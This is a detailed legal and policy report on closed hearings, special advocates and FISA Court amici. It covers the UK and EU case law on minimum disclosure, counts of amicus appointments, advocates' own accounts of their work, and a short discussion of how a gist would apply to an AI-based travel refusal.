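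The court gave the example of a man accused in the open case of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can offer an alibi or explain why he was there, even if he never learns who reported him. But if the open case consists of general assertions, and the decision rests solely or decisively on closed material, the hearing is unfair. The court applied this test to nine of the men, and four succeeded. The government had accused two of those four of raising money for terrorist groups, but had kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism.

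Four months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), often called *AF (No 3)*, nine judges of the House of Lords applied the ruling. They were unanimous and overruled any contrary suggestion in *MB* (Macdonald, 2009, in *New Judgment*). AF had shown that his links to the people named in the open case were innocent, but the real case against him was in the closed material. A trial judge had found that his special advocates had done everything reasonably possible but were ineffective because they had no instructions from him.

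The advocates told the judges that they agreed with a description by Sir Duncan Ouseley, then a High Court judge, of what cross-examination can achieve without instructions. It can test whether evidence is reliable and consistent and suggest innocent readings of it, but it cannot produce evidence that contradicts the central allegation or offer an explanation the advocate has not thought of. Ouseley added that a person who knows the allegation may give the advocate information to use as the advocate sees fit, without the government learning of it.

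Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, drew the rule from the Strasbourg judgment. The person must receive enough information about the allegations to give effective instructions, however strong the closed evidence is. The government need not reveal the details or sources of the evidence. If it will not disclose the gist of the allegations, it cannot rely on the material, and the order may fail.

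Phillips was less sure than Sedley that the rule was necessary for accuracy. Reasonable suspicion is a low threshold, and he thought experienced judges, helped by good advocates, could have recognised the unanswerable cases without much risk of injustice. But a suspicion can rest on facts that the person could easily explain, and he did not want to rely on a judge to tell those cases from the unanswerable ones. He also thought families and the public would resent a punishment that nobody had explained to them. Hoffmann believed the Strasbourg court was wrong, but followed it with regret because Britain had agreed to be bound by the Convention.

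If the refused traveller were entitled to this kind of disclosure, the words "high risk" would not be enough, because they are a general assertion that the traveller can only deny. A statement that the system gave weight to three trips to a named border town in a particular spring would be closer to the training-camp example, since the traveller could answer it. The rule is harder to apply to a score that combines hundreds of small signals, none of which amounts to an allegation. No court in this line of cases had to decide what the gist of such a score would be.

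### Minimum disclosure in the rest of Europe

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position under EU law in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived in Britain for 15 years when the government refused to let him back in on security grounds. He had special advocates, but the Special Immigration Appeals Commission gave most of its reasons in a closed judgment. The Court of Justice ruled that he must "in any event" be told the essence of the grounds, although the evidence itself could stay secret. The English Court of Appeal later read this as a minimum that the government had to meet even if disclosure harmed national security.

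The second *Kadi* judgment, six weeks after *ZZ*, concerned a procedure with no cleared advocate. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The court said that EU judges must be able to see any secret evidence behind such a decision and must decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, they must consider a summary or give the evidence less weight because the person could not answer it. EU officials had produced no evidence for their allegations, and the court upheld a lower EU court's decision to annul the freeze. The British gist cases lack the remedy of giving unanswered evidence less weight, which could suit an AI output whose reliability nobody outside the agency has been able to check.

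In *Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights applied a more flexible test. Romania had expelled two Pakistani students as security threats. The judges read classified documents that the students could not see, and nobody told the students what they were supposed to have done. Romanian law allowed lawyers with security clearance to read such files, but the students' lawyers had no clearance, and the judges did not tell the students that they could look for a lawyer who had it.

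The European Court of Human Rights held by 14 votes to 3 that the process had been unfair. It asked whether other safeguards, such as a cleared lawyer, made up for the missing information, and it set no single minimum for every expulsion. The less information the person was given, the stronger the safeguards had to be. The case arose under a protocol to the Convention that protects lawfully resident foreigners from arbitrary expulsion. Britain has not ratified that protocol.

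### When the government need not give a gist

The *AF* rule does not apply to every closed hearing. Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his security clearance after the police arrested his brother and a cousin in a terrorism investigation. He sued the Home Office for race and religious discrimination, and the employment tribunal adopted a closed procedure under its statutory rules. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the procedure was compatible with the Convention and that Tariq had no automatic right to a gist. Lord Kerr dissented on the second point.

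The majority relied on the fact that Tariq was seeking damages from his employer and the state was not restricting his liberty. It also reasoned that his advocate could examine the officials' reasons for withdrawing the clearance, which Tariq knew little about. That second argument is weaker than it looks, since a person accused of bad associations may be the only one able to explain them. Tariq took his complaint to Strasbourg, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected it in 2018.

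The same court had already gone further in *Regner v Czech Republic* (2017), where a senior defence official lost his security clearance on evidence that neither he nor any lawyer on his side could see. The court held, by ten votes to seven, that his hearing was fair because independent judges had unrestricted access to the file and could overturn the decision. The Convention therefore doesn't always require a cleared advocate when a job is at stake, though having one is not enough by itself when someone faces detention or a control order.

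Later cases showed that a person facing serious consequences is not always entitled to a gist of the closed evidence. In *C3, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Foreign* (High Court, 2026), a British woman in a Syrian detention camp challenged the foreign secretary's refusal to help her and three of her children return. The camp authorities would release them only if Britain officially requested it. The government defended its refusal with closed evidence that she was a security risk, and she asked for enough disclosure to answer it.

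Mr Justice Jay refused to order more disclosure. The *AF* rule comes from Article 6 of the Convention, which protects a fair trial when a court decides a person's "civil rights and obligations". Strasbourg judges exclude some disputes with the state from this category, including many tax cases, cases on the entry and deportation of foreigners, and others that concern what they call the "hard core of public-authority prerogatives". Jay thought consular help belonged with these, whatever the effect on the family. He nevertheless called the consequences immense and placed the case at the top end of the scale. He said the special advocates were doing an excellent job but lacked C3's instructions, and that he would have ordered more disclosure if Article 6 had applied.

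A foreigner who challenges a British visa refusal falls outside Article 6, so the judge has no duty under *AF* to order a gist that would damage national security. Under the ordinary rules of the closed procedure, the foreigner may still get a summary that is safe to disclose. EU law is a little more favourable. In a 2020 ruling on visa refusals, the Court of Justice required the refusing state to name any other member state that had objected and, where appropriate, to give the essence of the objection.

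The leading current British ruling on this question is *R (Ansari) v Chief Constable of North Wales Police* (2026). Fahad Ansari, a solicitor who represented Hamas in its attempt to end its ban in Britain, was returning from a family holiday when police stopped him at a port. They took his phone and copied its contents under Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which lets officers question travellers without suspecting them of anything. The phone held about 15 years of personal and work material, much of it confidential to his clients. He challenged the stop, the police relied on closed material, and he asked for a gist, or summary, of that material.

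*Policing Disclosure* (Tan, 2026) explains that Ansari argued he could give an innocent explanation if he knew why the police had stopped him. He also argued that the examination of his data was still going on. The police replied that the court had to decide whether they had a lawful basis for the search, not whether a secret allegation was true. A special advocate could argue about the lawful basis without the client's help.

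Mr Justice Chamberlain assumed that Article 6 applied but ruled against Ansari. The Supreme Court had held in *Haralambous* (2018) that a person challenging a search warrant has no right to *AF* disclosure. The judge thought a phone seizure was similar because it involved no allegation against Ansari and put him under no new legal duty. If it led to a prosecution, he would have the full protection of a criminal trial.

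The judge did not accept all of the police's reasoning. He held that challenging a decision's rationality, rather than its factual correctness, did not by itself rule out a gist. This matters for decisions that rely on AI, because people often have to challenge official decisions as irrational. *Schedule 7 Stop and Search* (2026), published by 5 Essex Chambers, where one of the police's barristers practises, says the test depends mainly on the nature of the right in issue.

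Chamberlain also rejected the intermediate gist suggested in some earlier judgments, which might give a person with a moderately serious case more than the statute required but less than *AF* disclosure. He asked why a court should accept damage to national security to provide a hearing that still denied the person an effective challenge. He added that courts are badly placed to decide how much damage is acceptable in each type of case. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police*, this means *AF* disclosure is either required, as in detention and asset-freezing cases, or not required, as in job vetting.

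His argument is persuasive if *AF* disclosure is the least that can help an advocate, but less so if help comes in degrees. A single date might let Ansari prove that the police had confused him with someone else, even if he still could not answer the rest of their case. But allowing such partial disclosure would require judges to decide in each case how much harm was justified to reveal a useful date, and parties would litigate every such decision. The binary rule is more predictable, but much depends on the choice of category, which Tan calls the thornier question.

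Ansari's supporters object to the result more than to the method. The campaign group CAGE says in *Fahad Ansari Goes to Court of Appeal After High Court Rubber Stamps* (2026) that a traveller who is prosecuted for refusing to give officers a password gets more disclosure than one who cooperates and then sues. The comparison is partly fair, but the first traveller also risks a criminal conviction, and people facing that kind of consequence have always had the strongest protections. Chamberlain refused permission to appeal in April 2026, and CAGE said that Ansari would ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

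### Cleared lawyers in American courts

American judges have treated a cleared lawyer as one of several measures the government should consider. In 2004 the US Treasury froze the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, and then designated it a supporter of terrorism, relying partly on classified evidence. In *Al Haramain v Department of the Treasury* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states weighed the charity's interests, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. It held that the Treasury could use classified evidence but had violated due process by not trying to reduce the resulting unfairness. The Treasury could have offered an unclassified summary or let a security-cleared lawyer for the charity read the material.

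The charity nevertheless lost on this point because the judges read the classified record and concluded that the error was harmless, as better procedures would not have changed the result. This is close to the "makes no difference" reasoning that the House of Lords had abandoned three years earlier. It is also open to Sedley's objection, since the American judges reached their conclusion without hearing the charity's answer to the secret evidence.

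The same appeals court considered the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding aircraft, in *Kashem v Barr* (2019). The government had told the American citizens who sued only some of the reasons for their listing, and they sought fuller disclosure and a live hearing, among other things. The court held that the government's procedures were adequate. The government did not have to use a cleared lawyer or a summary where it reasonably concluded that neither was workable, and the judges could inspect the withheld material themselves. *Al Haramain* requires an agency to seriously consider using a cleared lawyer, but *Kashem* gives it considerable freedom to decide against one. Neither ruling guarantees the individual a minimum amount of information in every case, whereas *AF* does for people under control orders.

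### Closed hearings as an alternative to no trial

The British government mainly defends closed procedures by arguing that courts could not try some claims without them. Its lawyer in *Al Rawi* in 2011, Jonathan Crow, argued that under public interest immunity a defendant with a complete answer in its secret files might have to concede the claim, or the court might strike the claim out, as it did with the police informer's claim in *Carnduff*. He also relied on the scale of the task, since the former detainees' claims involved perhaps 250,000 relevant documents. The government might have to seek immunity for 140,000 of them, which could take three years even with the 60 lawyers already assigned to the work.

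Dyson did not think the cases supported the argument. *Carnduff* was the only one cited to the Supreme Court in which secrecy had prevented a trial altogether, and he considered such cases too rare to justify changing the way courts try ordinary claims. He agreed with Lord Clarke that a closed procedure would save no time, since somebody would still have to sort through the documents. He also noted that a government holding the secret documents knows whether they help its case and can choose its procedure accordingly, while the claimant has to guess.

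The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) lists Hope, Brown and Kerr as agreeing with Dyson, while Phillips reached the same result for different reasons. Lord Mance and Lady Hale would have allowed a closed procedure if the claimant consented to it in order to save the claim. Consent would answer much of the objection, but Hope worried that claimants would come under pressure to agree, and Dyson left the question of consent open. The majority held that only Parliament could introduce closed trials into ordinary civil claims. *Al Rawi* and *Tariq*, decided on the same day, are consistent because Parliament had authorised the tribunal's procedure in *Tariq*.

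Whether "no trial" is worse than a closed one depends on who would suffer if the case collapsed. In *Carnduff* the informer lost any chance of payment, so a closed hearing might have been better for him, as Dyson admitted. In a control order case, the government is taking the action, so if it cannot prove its case without secret material that it refuses to summarise, the order falls and the person goes free. That may endanger the public, but it does not deny the person a trial. In *Al Rawi* the government settled the former detainees' claims on confidential terms before the Supreme Court heard the appeal. The government lost the chance to defend itself, and the public lost a judgment on whether the government's agencies had been complicit in torture.

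Recent practice gives the government's argument some support. Chamberlain records that the detainee in *Al-Libi*, who alleges similar complicity, consented to the declaration that allowed closed material in his case. C3 did the same in hers. Claimants who choose a closed hearing presumably think it better than the alternatives, but the law limits their options, and they may have no other realistic way to get the documents.

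Judges have also allowed closed hearings in more situations than *Al Rawi* seemed to permit. In *Haralambous*, the Supreme Court reasoned that if a lower court can lawfully issue a search warrant on secret evidence, the High Court must be able to see the same evidence when it reviews the warrant. The Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan* describes a case in which the High Court used the 2013 Act for national security material and its own inherent power for other sensitive material, with special advocates throughout. That case concerned a witness to a public inquiry, so it does not necessarily mean that a company could protect its software in the same way.

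The argument about untriable claims is a strong reason to give the traveller a closed hearing. Even without a gist, the hearing would offer some chance of success, whereas the refusal would stand if the court struck out the challenge. But the argument gives no reason to withhold a gist from someone who could use it, and the Canadian court in *Harkat* required both a closed hearing and minimum disclosure.

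Dyson also saw no objection to a smaller role for cleared advocates. A special advocate can take part in the public interest immunity process, arguing in private that the government should release particular documents. In the traveller's case, an advocate might use that process to get the system's error rates into open court while the government kept its intelligence sources secret.

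## How often cleared advocates are appointed and what the numbers can show

The fairness rulings are mostly about hearings in which a cleared advocate took part, or could have. In the FISA Court, an amicus seldom takes part. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which has given the number of appointments each year since 2015, records 19 from 2015 to 2020. Nearly half of them, nine, came in 2018. The courts made four in 2015, three in 2020, two in 2019 and one in 2016, but none in 2017. The government made 7,283 applications over those six years, or about 383 for each appointment.

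The number of cases with an amicus may be even smaller, because the office counts two amici in one case as two appointments and counts a lawyer twice if they follow a case from the FISA Court to its appeal court. In 2015 three people received the four appointments, according to the official text quoted in emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018), a post on a national-security blog. The judges made all four under their general power to appoint, rather than their duty to do so for new or significant legal questions.

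The ratio of one in 383 also makes the court look more reluctant to appoint an amicus than it was, because it includes ordinary applications to watch one person, which mostly fall outside the amicus scheme. It would be better to count only the applications that raised a new or significant question, but only the judges decide which ones do.

### Questions with an obvious answer

In June 2015 Judge F. Dennis Saylor broadly interpreted the exception for cases in which an amicus would be inappropriate. He had to decide whether the USA FREEDOM Act had revived the government's power to collect business records, which had lapsed just before Congress passed the Act. The government had used that power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Saylor accepted that the question was novel and significant, but he thought it had only one reasonable answer and ruled that an amicus is not appropriate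 in such cases.

This saves time when the answer is obvious. However, the judge decides whether it is obvious after hearing only the government, which is when Lord Justice Sedley thought judges were most likely to get this wrong. Patel and Koreh (2022), in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, would have expected an amicus in three matters: the lapse, the first applications of the new Act's provisions, and the approval of Section 702 surveillance in 2016–17.

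The court appointed no amicus in 2017, but it did tell the government that it was considering one for certain proposed applications. The government then withdrew or changed them, and the question no longer arose. In a post, emptywheel counts three such cases and concludes that the government wanted to avoid the review. That is plausible, but the official category also covers cases where the government simply found an easier way to get what it needed. If emptywheel is right, the prospect of an amicus led the government to withdraw or change three applications that year.

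Outcomes can also change without an amicus's involvement. In April 2017 the National Security Agency stopped part of its "upstream" collection, which takes messages from the internet's main cables. Patel and Koreh point out that amici had no part in the agency's decisions to cut back programmes that it could not run lawfully. If an amicus had been present, someone who looked only at outcomes might have credited the amicus with the change.

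### Since amici became part of the Section 702 reviews

In 2024, Congress made appointing an amicus the default in the yearly Section 702 reviews, and the courts made seven appointments that year, involving five people. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 352 other applications in 2024, or about 50 for each appointment. No judge found that an amicus would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The rise from three appointments in 2020 is consistent with the new requirement, but there were nine in 2018, before it existed.

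Amici have since taken part in at least one full review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) reported that the court appointed amici before it approved the programme's renewal in March 2025. The government had a separate request pending to use Section 702 against drug trafficking. The amici had the fairly narrow task of advising how the legal interpretations behind that request would affect the way agencies applied the general rules. The court approved the drug request in April, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

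The 2026 review was more critical. In an opinion dated 17 March, a judge objected to tools that let analysts filter messages, reportedly because some uses amounted to searches for Americans' information and should have had extra protection. According to Starks (2026), in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, the government had still not released the opinion by late October, more than a month after the legal deadline. Until the government releases it, outsiders cannot tell whether an amicus raised the problem or the judge found it alone.

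Section 702 lapsed in the summer of 2026, but a court ruling allows collection to continue until March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes senior Democrats still pressing for renewal on 20 November. If they fail, amici will have no yearly reviews to take part in.

The 2024 duty does not cover applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches, so it probably does not explain most of the recent rise in the share that judges modified or denied. In 2024 judges modified or at least partly denied 79 of 308 proposed applications, or about 26%. In 2025 they did so for 100 of 257, or 39%, including three complete denials (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). The court had gained more amici, but most of the rise probably has other causes, such as different judges, weaker applications or a different mix of targets.

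Judges also challenge requests without help from an amicus. In 2024 they modified or partly denied 87 requests of all kinds but made only seven appointments, so they must have acted without an amicus in nearly all of these cases. A former chief judge of the court made the same point in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026).

The number of modifications depends on when the counting starts. The Administrative Office counts changes from the first draft of an application, and found 82 for 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice counts only changes to final applications, and found eight among those for electronic surveillance. The second figure leaves out most of the court's influence, and probably most of any amicus's influence too.

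### A bill to put an amicus in every application

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill on 2 April 2026 that would greatly increase these numbers. The U.S. Congress' *Protecting Americans from Unauthorized Surveillance Act* (2026) would require the court to appoint an amicus for each application for electronic surveillance under Title I of the surveillance law. There were 294 such applications in 2024, including those that also sought a physical search.

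The bill would also create a FISA Oversight Office inside the Justice Department to evaluate every such application. If the office thought the government might not have shown probable cause, it could join the case as a party and challenge the application. It would have to do so if the target was an American and the evidence did not clearly meet the standard. Agencies would have to give the office all available evidence from an investigation into an American, much more than an amicus can demand now. Both parts of the bill would have covered Carter Page's case.

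The bill's new rule would replace the whole paragraph of the law that now contains the duty to appoint amici in Section 702 reviews, and it mentions only Title I. As written, the bill therefore seems to add an amicus to every request to watch one person while dropping the requirement for the Section 702 programme, which had 349,823 foreign targets in 2025. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed the bill as in committee in August 2026.

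### The British counts

British ministers must report to Parliament every year on closed material procedures under the 2013 Act. In the first year the government asked to use secret evidence five times, according to the BBC's *How many times did court doors close?*. The first report gave only totals. In *The rise of the secret trial*, McNamara (2014) described how the Bingham Centre, a legal research institute, tried to match the totals to known cases, and found their accuracy hard to verify. Later reports gave more detail, and since Ouseley's review they have included a list of cases.

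The two latest reports give these figures:

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications by a secretary of state | 37 | 12 |
| Applications by anyone else | 1 | 1 |
| Declarations allowing closed material | 28 | 16 |
| Declarations revoked | 0 | 0 |
| Closed judgments on the substance of a case | 2 | 5 |
| Open judgments on the substance of a case | 3 | 6 |

Declarations outnumber applications in the second year because judges also decided requests from earlier years. None of the 51 applications came from an excluded party. The two under "anyone else" came from the Northern Ireland police and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a government minister. A solicitor for the claimants in one Northern Ireland case applied in 2021, but the great majority of applications come from the state.

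The fall from 38 applications to 13 does not mean that the government became less secretive. The government made at least 15 of the 38, and 11 of the 13, in cases that Afghans had brought over relocation to Britain. Those cases also account for much of the earlier rise in applications.

The totals also leave out many closed hearings because they cover only the 2013 Act. They omit the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which has its own closed procedure, and cases where a court relies on its inherent power, as the High Court partly did for the witness to the Afghanistan inquiry. The totals don't count special advocates either, and the government can apply for a declaration and settle before any advocate has read a document.

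The Ministry of Justice's case lists rarely show who won. Its *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) for the year to June 2024 and the edition for the following year both have an outcome column, but the usual entries are "Ongoing" and "Concluded". The later edition lists 62 cases, and its outcome column shows a winner in only one, in which two people sued the Northern Ireland police for wrongful arrest. The police applied for closed material in January 2016, and the claimants lost in 2025.

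The list records no judgment on the substance for 18 of the 26 cases marked as concluded. One of the 18 was an Afghan relocation claim that settled six weeks after the government applied for closed material. The case closest to the refused traveller's is that of HMX, whose work visa the home secretary had cancelled. The court allowed closed material in October 2022 and the case has ended, but the list does not give the result.

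### Why a success rate would not be enough

If the ministry filled in the missing results and they showed that excluded parties had won 20% of their cases, that could mean that advocates achieve little, or that the government is usually right and advocates find most of its mistakes. It could also mean that the government settles its weakest cases before judgment, perhaps because an advocate has exposed the weakness. Claimants may also settle because they have run out of money.

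To tell these apart, a researcher would need similar cases without an advocate, which are hard to find in Britain because every contested closed hearing under the 2013 Act must have one. The FISA Court has plenty of applications without an amicus, but judges appoint amici mainly for difficult legal questions, so any difference in outcomes between those cases and routine requests could reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than the work of the amicus.

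Difficult cases could make amici look worse or better than they are. Patel and Koreh found that the court had mostly rejected amici's legal arguments over five years and usually agreed with the government. The court may have been deferring to the government, or the government may have had the better argument in most of the published cases. Chin warns that the opinions the government releases may not be representative. Researchers also cannot see the reasons in a closed British judgment, where a judge would say whether the advocate had undermined a witness.

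### A study that could measure the effect

Cleared researchers could measure the advocates' effect much better. For each closed case in a random sample, two of them would separately read the full file as well as the closed judgment. They would list the allegations as the government first served them, the advocate's objections, and anything the government then withdrew, corrected or disclosed. They would also record whether the judge accepted an objection from the advocate or had already noticed the problem. They could then publish the totals, and how often they agreed with each other, without revealing secrets. The letters between the two sides matter most, because an allegation that the government drops before the hearing may never appear in the judgment.

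This would show what advocates contribute, but the reviewers would still have to guess what the judge would have done alone. An experiment could reduce the guesswork by having retired judges with clearances decide old cases from the files, with a random half of the judges not shown the advocate's submissions or cross-examination. If the two groups usually reached the same results, the advocate's work probably made little difference. A difference between the groups would not show which was right, so the study should include cases in which later evidence settled the facts.

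The FISA Court could run a stronger test by choosing at random which live applications get an amicus. Its general power to appoint amici might allow this, though judges might doubt that a lottery is a proper use of that power. If amici raised the share of applications that judges modify or deny from 26%, the 2024 figure, to 40%, the court would need about 175 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. That total of 350 is slightly more than the court received in all of 2024. A smaller effect would take several years to detect.

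More modifications would not necessarily mean better decisions, so the study would also need an independent check of the facts in both groups, like the inspector general's review that found the errors in the Page applications. Researchers could then see whether fewer mistakes remained when an amicus had read the papers. Lieu's bill would rule out this comparison if it took effect everywhere at once, but Congress could phase it in by lottery.

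## What cleared advocates and reviewers say about the work

Until someone does such a study, most of what outsiders know about closed hearings comes from people who have sat in them. They cannot describe the secret material, and nearly all of them have a stake in how well the system seems to work. But only they can say whether the papers arrived in time or whether the judge listened.

### Interviews with the FISA Court's amici

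Simon Chin, then a student at Yale Law School, wrote to all seven lawyers who had served on the FISA Court's panel of amici and to others the court had appointed for single cases. Six current and former amici agreed to talk, nearly all anonymously. Chin also interviewed two former judges of the surveillance courts and three former senior government lawyers, and published the results in 2021. The quotations come from Chin's notes, and the law journal's editors checked them.

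Chin describes the amici's impact as "limited, but positive". The positive effects were mostly on the judges' attitude and the working conditions. One amicus recalled that most judges were unenthusiastic at first but changed their minds once they found the amici's work useful. Another partly credited the change of presiding judge in January 2020, when James Boasberg replaced Rosemary Collyer. That month Boasberg appointed an amicus, David Kris, to help the court assess the FBI's proposed reforms after the Carter Page affair, although no new question of law required it.

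Amy Jeffress, an amicus in the 2015 Section 702 review, could read her classified papers only in a conference room at the Justice Department, her opponent in the review. She could not use the room after five o'clock or at weekends. By 2021 the amici had their own suite in Washington's federal courthouse, with secure computers and access at any hour.

The amici still had no security-cleared staff. An amicus working alone had nobody to help with research or proofread a brief, while the Justice Department had a division of specialists. One amicus told Chin that the work would have been better if someone had been able to look it over. Jeffress seems to have avoided this problem in at least two cases, in which the court also appointed junior lawyers from her firm.

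Two amici thought access to information needed reform more than anything else. In 2015 Jeffress argued that the FBI's rules for handling intercepted messages differed from a version the court had approved in 2011. She had the court's earlier ruling but not the 2011 rules, so she could not tell whether the wording had changed. The court also refused, at least once, to let an amicus consult another member of the panel, although both had high-level clearances. The amici wanted to see all relevant government information unless there was a serious security objection, to read every past decision in full, and to consult each other without asking permission.

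In October 2018 the courts added three technology experts to the list of amici. One of them, Ben Johnson, later worked with Kris on a case about surveillance of foreigners. A lawyer and an engineer can therefore work together on a secret file, as the refused traveller's advocate would need to, but only if a judge appoints the engineer.

The amici disagreed about what their job was. Two saw their role as similar to that of a judge's law clerk, giving their own view of the law even if it favoured the government. Two others thought they should argue for Americans' privacy and civil liberties, and another would do some of each. The 2015 Act allows all these readings. A person under surveillance might therefore have an amicus who argues against the government or one who gives the judge a second opinion, depending on whom the court chose.

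### John Cline's resignation

John Cline was the only member of the original panel with much experience defending people in criminal cases involving foreign-intelligence surveillance. The courts named him an amicus in 2015 but never gave him a case, and he told Chin that he had "no contact with the court." He resigned in December 2017, writing that his presence might suggest that "I am participating in the courts' work, when in fact I am not."

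Cline, the one defence lawyer among the five original amici, could have received no cases by chance rather than because the judges avoided him. The courts appointed very few amici in those years, and his letter mentioned that some of the others had received no cases either. Three of the five had worked for the Justice Department, and one amicus explained that few other people had both a clearance and the right experience when the court had to fill the panel within 180 days. Cline's warning about appearances holds whether or not the judges avoided him, since a panel of five looks like a safeguard even if the judges seldom use it.

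Cline also doubted that amici could have caught the errors in the applications to watch Page. He said neither an amicus nor the court knows the underlying facts or has investigators, so the court must take "what the government says pretty much at face value". Robert Litt, a former chief lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, thought an amicus who read only the application would add little, and that nobody had ever given an outsider the full investigative file. Other amici disagreed, arguing that an experienced litigator would know where an application was poorly supported and what to ask the government.

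Both sides may be right about different errors. Good questions can expose a weak inference or a missing date, but they are much less likely to uncover a fact that the FBI left out without a trace. An advocate who had the traveller's risk score but not the system's testing records would face much the same limit.

One amicus described a hearing in which the judge took up the amicus's questions and pressed the government to answer them. Chin treats such accounts as subjective and finds little sign in the published decisions that amici changed outcomes. Litt and Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, said amici had not damaged intelligence gathering. Their evidence carries some weight because opponents of the 2015 reform, including former officials, had predicted that they would. Litt added that the clearest benefit was public confidence, but that will not reassure anyone who thinks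 amici mainly make the process look fairer than it is.

The 2024 duty to appoint amici in Section 702 reviews partly addresses the complaint about idle amici. But it also limits the issues they may address, which takes away some of the freedom two of Chin's amici had felt to raise problems beyond the court's questions. Appointing more amici also does not, in itself, get any of them a missing document or a colleague's advice.

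### Special advocates' evidence in Britain

British special advocates have talked publicly about their work for much longer. In February 2010, three of them described its difficulties to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. *Control Orders* (Worthington, 2010) reproduces the session. When the government later proposed extending closed procedures to ordinary civil claims, the advocates called the plan "insupportable". According to openDemocracy, Kenneth Clarke, the justice secretary, told the committee that their submission had caused him the greatest concern.

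When the government narrowed the plan to national security cases, fifty special advocates welcomed the change but said ministers had still not justified the plan, UK Human Rights Blog reported in *Government has still not made case for "inherently unfair" secret trials* (2012). Parliament passed the Act in 2013. The charity JUSTICE had called in 2009 for an end to all secret evidence, but since the Act passed, the advocates have mostly asked for the means to do their job properly.

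Special advocates' fullest account of their work is the submission that 33 of them sent to Sir Duncan Ouseley's review in 2021. Between them, the 33 had worked on every case under the Justice and Security Act 2013. On 8 June their support office asked the government to clear the submission for publication, and it got an answer on 24 June, six days before the deadline for evidence. The advocates also complained on the UK Human Rights Blog about objections to their taking part in public debate at all. Ouseley had not heard of any special advocate accidentally disclosing a secret.

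Ouseley's terms of reference allowed him to examine how the Act worked but not whether Parliament should have passed it. He invited written evidence, asked the government and the advocates' support office further questions, and compiled a list of 52 cases. His report, which the Ministry of Justice published in 2022, is therefore good evidence on delays and staffing. It is weaker on fairness, because he measured the system against Parliament's aims.

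The advocates said that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents at first and leave the advocate to argue for the release of each harmless passage. This slows the case and wastes the early period when the advocate can talk freely with the excluded party. If the government releases a passage months later, by then the advocate needs permission to ask the party about it.

The government replied that advocates were using communication requests to open up closed material, and that checking the requests took a lot of time. Ouseley did not decide who was at fault. He recommended a practice direction that would press the government to disclose as much as possible as early as possible, and press advocates to drop requests with no real prospect of success.

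**The communication bar.** In 2012 a minister promised to try to answer procedural requests within 24 hours. The advocates told Ouseley that the government did not meet this target, and that their input often arrived after the deadline it concerned. They also said it quite often refused to pass on messages that hinted at the strength of the closed case, more so when the advocate was optimistic about the claim than when the advocate was pessimistic.

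If they are right, an excluded party is more likely to hear discouraging than encouraging news from the advocate, and might settle for too little. A shrewd solicitor could also start to take silence as a good sign, which would defeat the purpose of the refusals. Ouseley saw no objection to an advocate giving a general view of the odds, without reasons, once the government had cleared it. He doubted that this would reveal more than the government's own settlement offer did.

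Most of the damages claims in the review ended in a settlement. Ouseley noticed that the government tended to settle after the argument over disclosure but before it had to hand anything over. An advocate who wins that argument may therefore help to produce a payment, with no document or judgment to record the success. Ouseley did not claim this, since the terms are confidential and the government may settle for many reasons.

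**Experts and witnesses.** Special advocates may call evidence in closed hearings, but they described this power as largely illusory. Ouseley found that they had called expert witnesses in only one piece of litigation, brought by three claimants known as K, A and B, who lost. He knew of no case in which any other kind of witness had testified for a claimant in a closed hearing. The advocates proposed no rule change, and Ouseley recorded the complaint without making a recommendation, so the government had nothing to answer. The lack of witnesses may be the most serious complaint in the submission for someone like the refused traveller, whose advocate would need a statistician.

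By October 2015 the Special Advocates' Support Office was so short of staff that advocates feared for their own professional standards. Support improved in 2016, declined again at the end of 2017 and recovered from mid-2018. Training had almost stopped, and new advocates learned on the job. Money was only part of the problem, because many potential recruits did not want to be vetted for a high-level clearance.

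Conditions were worse in Northern Ireland, where advocates had no secure room of their own in Belfast and had to make appointments to read their papers at government sites some distance away. Ouseley thought the long history of complaints, followed by repairs that came late and did not last, showed "real substance" in what the advocates said.

Government ministers had told Parliament that advocates on both sides would have a searchable database of summaries of closed judgments. The Home Office created one in 2012 and then let it lapse. Judges later set up a secure library at the Royal Courts of Justice in London, which held the closed judgments on paper without a searchable index. Ouseley visited it and reported that no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

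He did not think the lack of a working database had clearly put advocates at a disadvantage, because the government's lawyers had none either. But those lawyers could search their own files and ask colleagues who remembered earlier cases. The amici in Washington made a similar complaint about past rulings. If a court had already found a fault in a secret AI system, the next person's advocate might never hear of it.

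### The government's reply

The UK government answered Ouseley's 20 recommendations in May 2024, 18 months after it published his report. These were its replies on the points that affect special advocates most:

| Problem | Reply in May 2024 and later action |
|---|---|
| Advocates had no express right to plead points found in closed material | Accepted; in the rules since April 2026 |
| The rules required a judge's permission for every message | Accepted; the rules now let the government agree to a message |
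| No formal guidance on disclosure and contact | Accepted; officials were still consulting on the content in October 2025 |
| No searchable record of closed judgments | Accepted, with a promise of two databases, one of summaries and one of full judgments |
| No support office in Belfast | Accepted; the search for a site had begun |
| Too little training | The government was discussing an increase with the support office |
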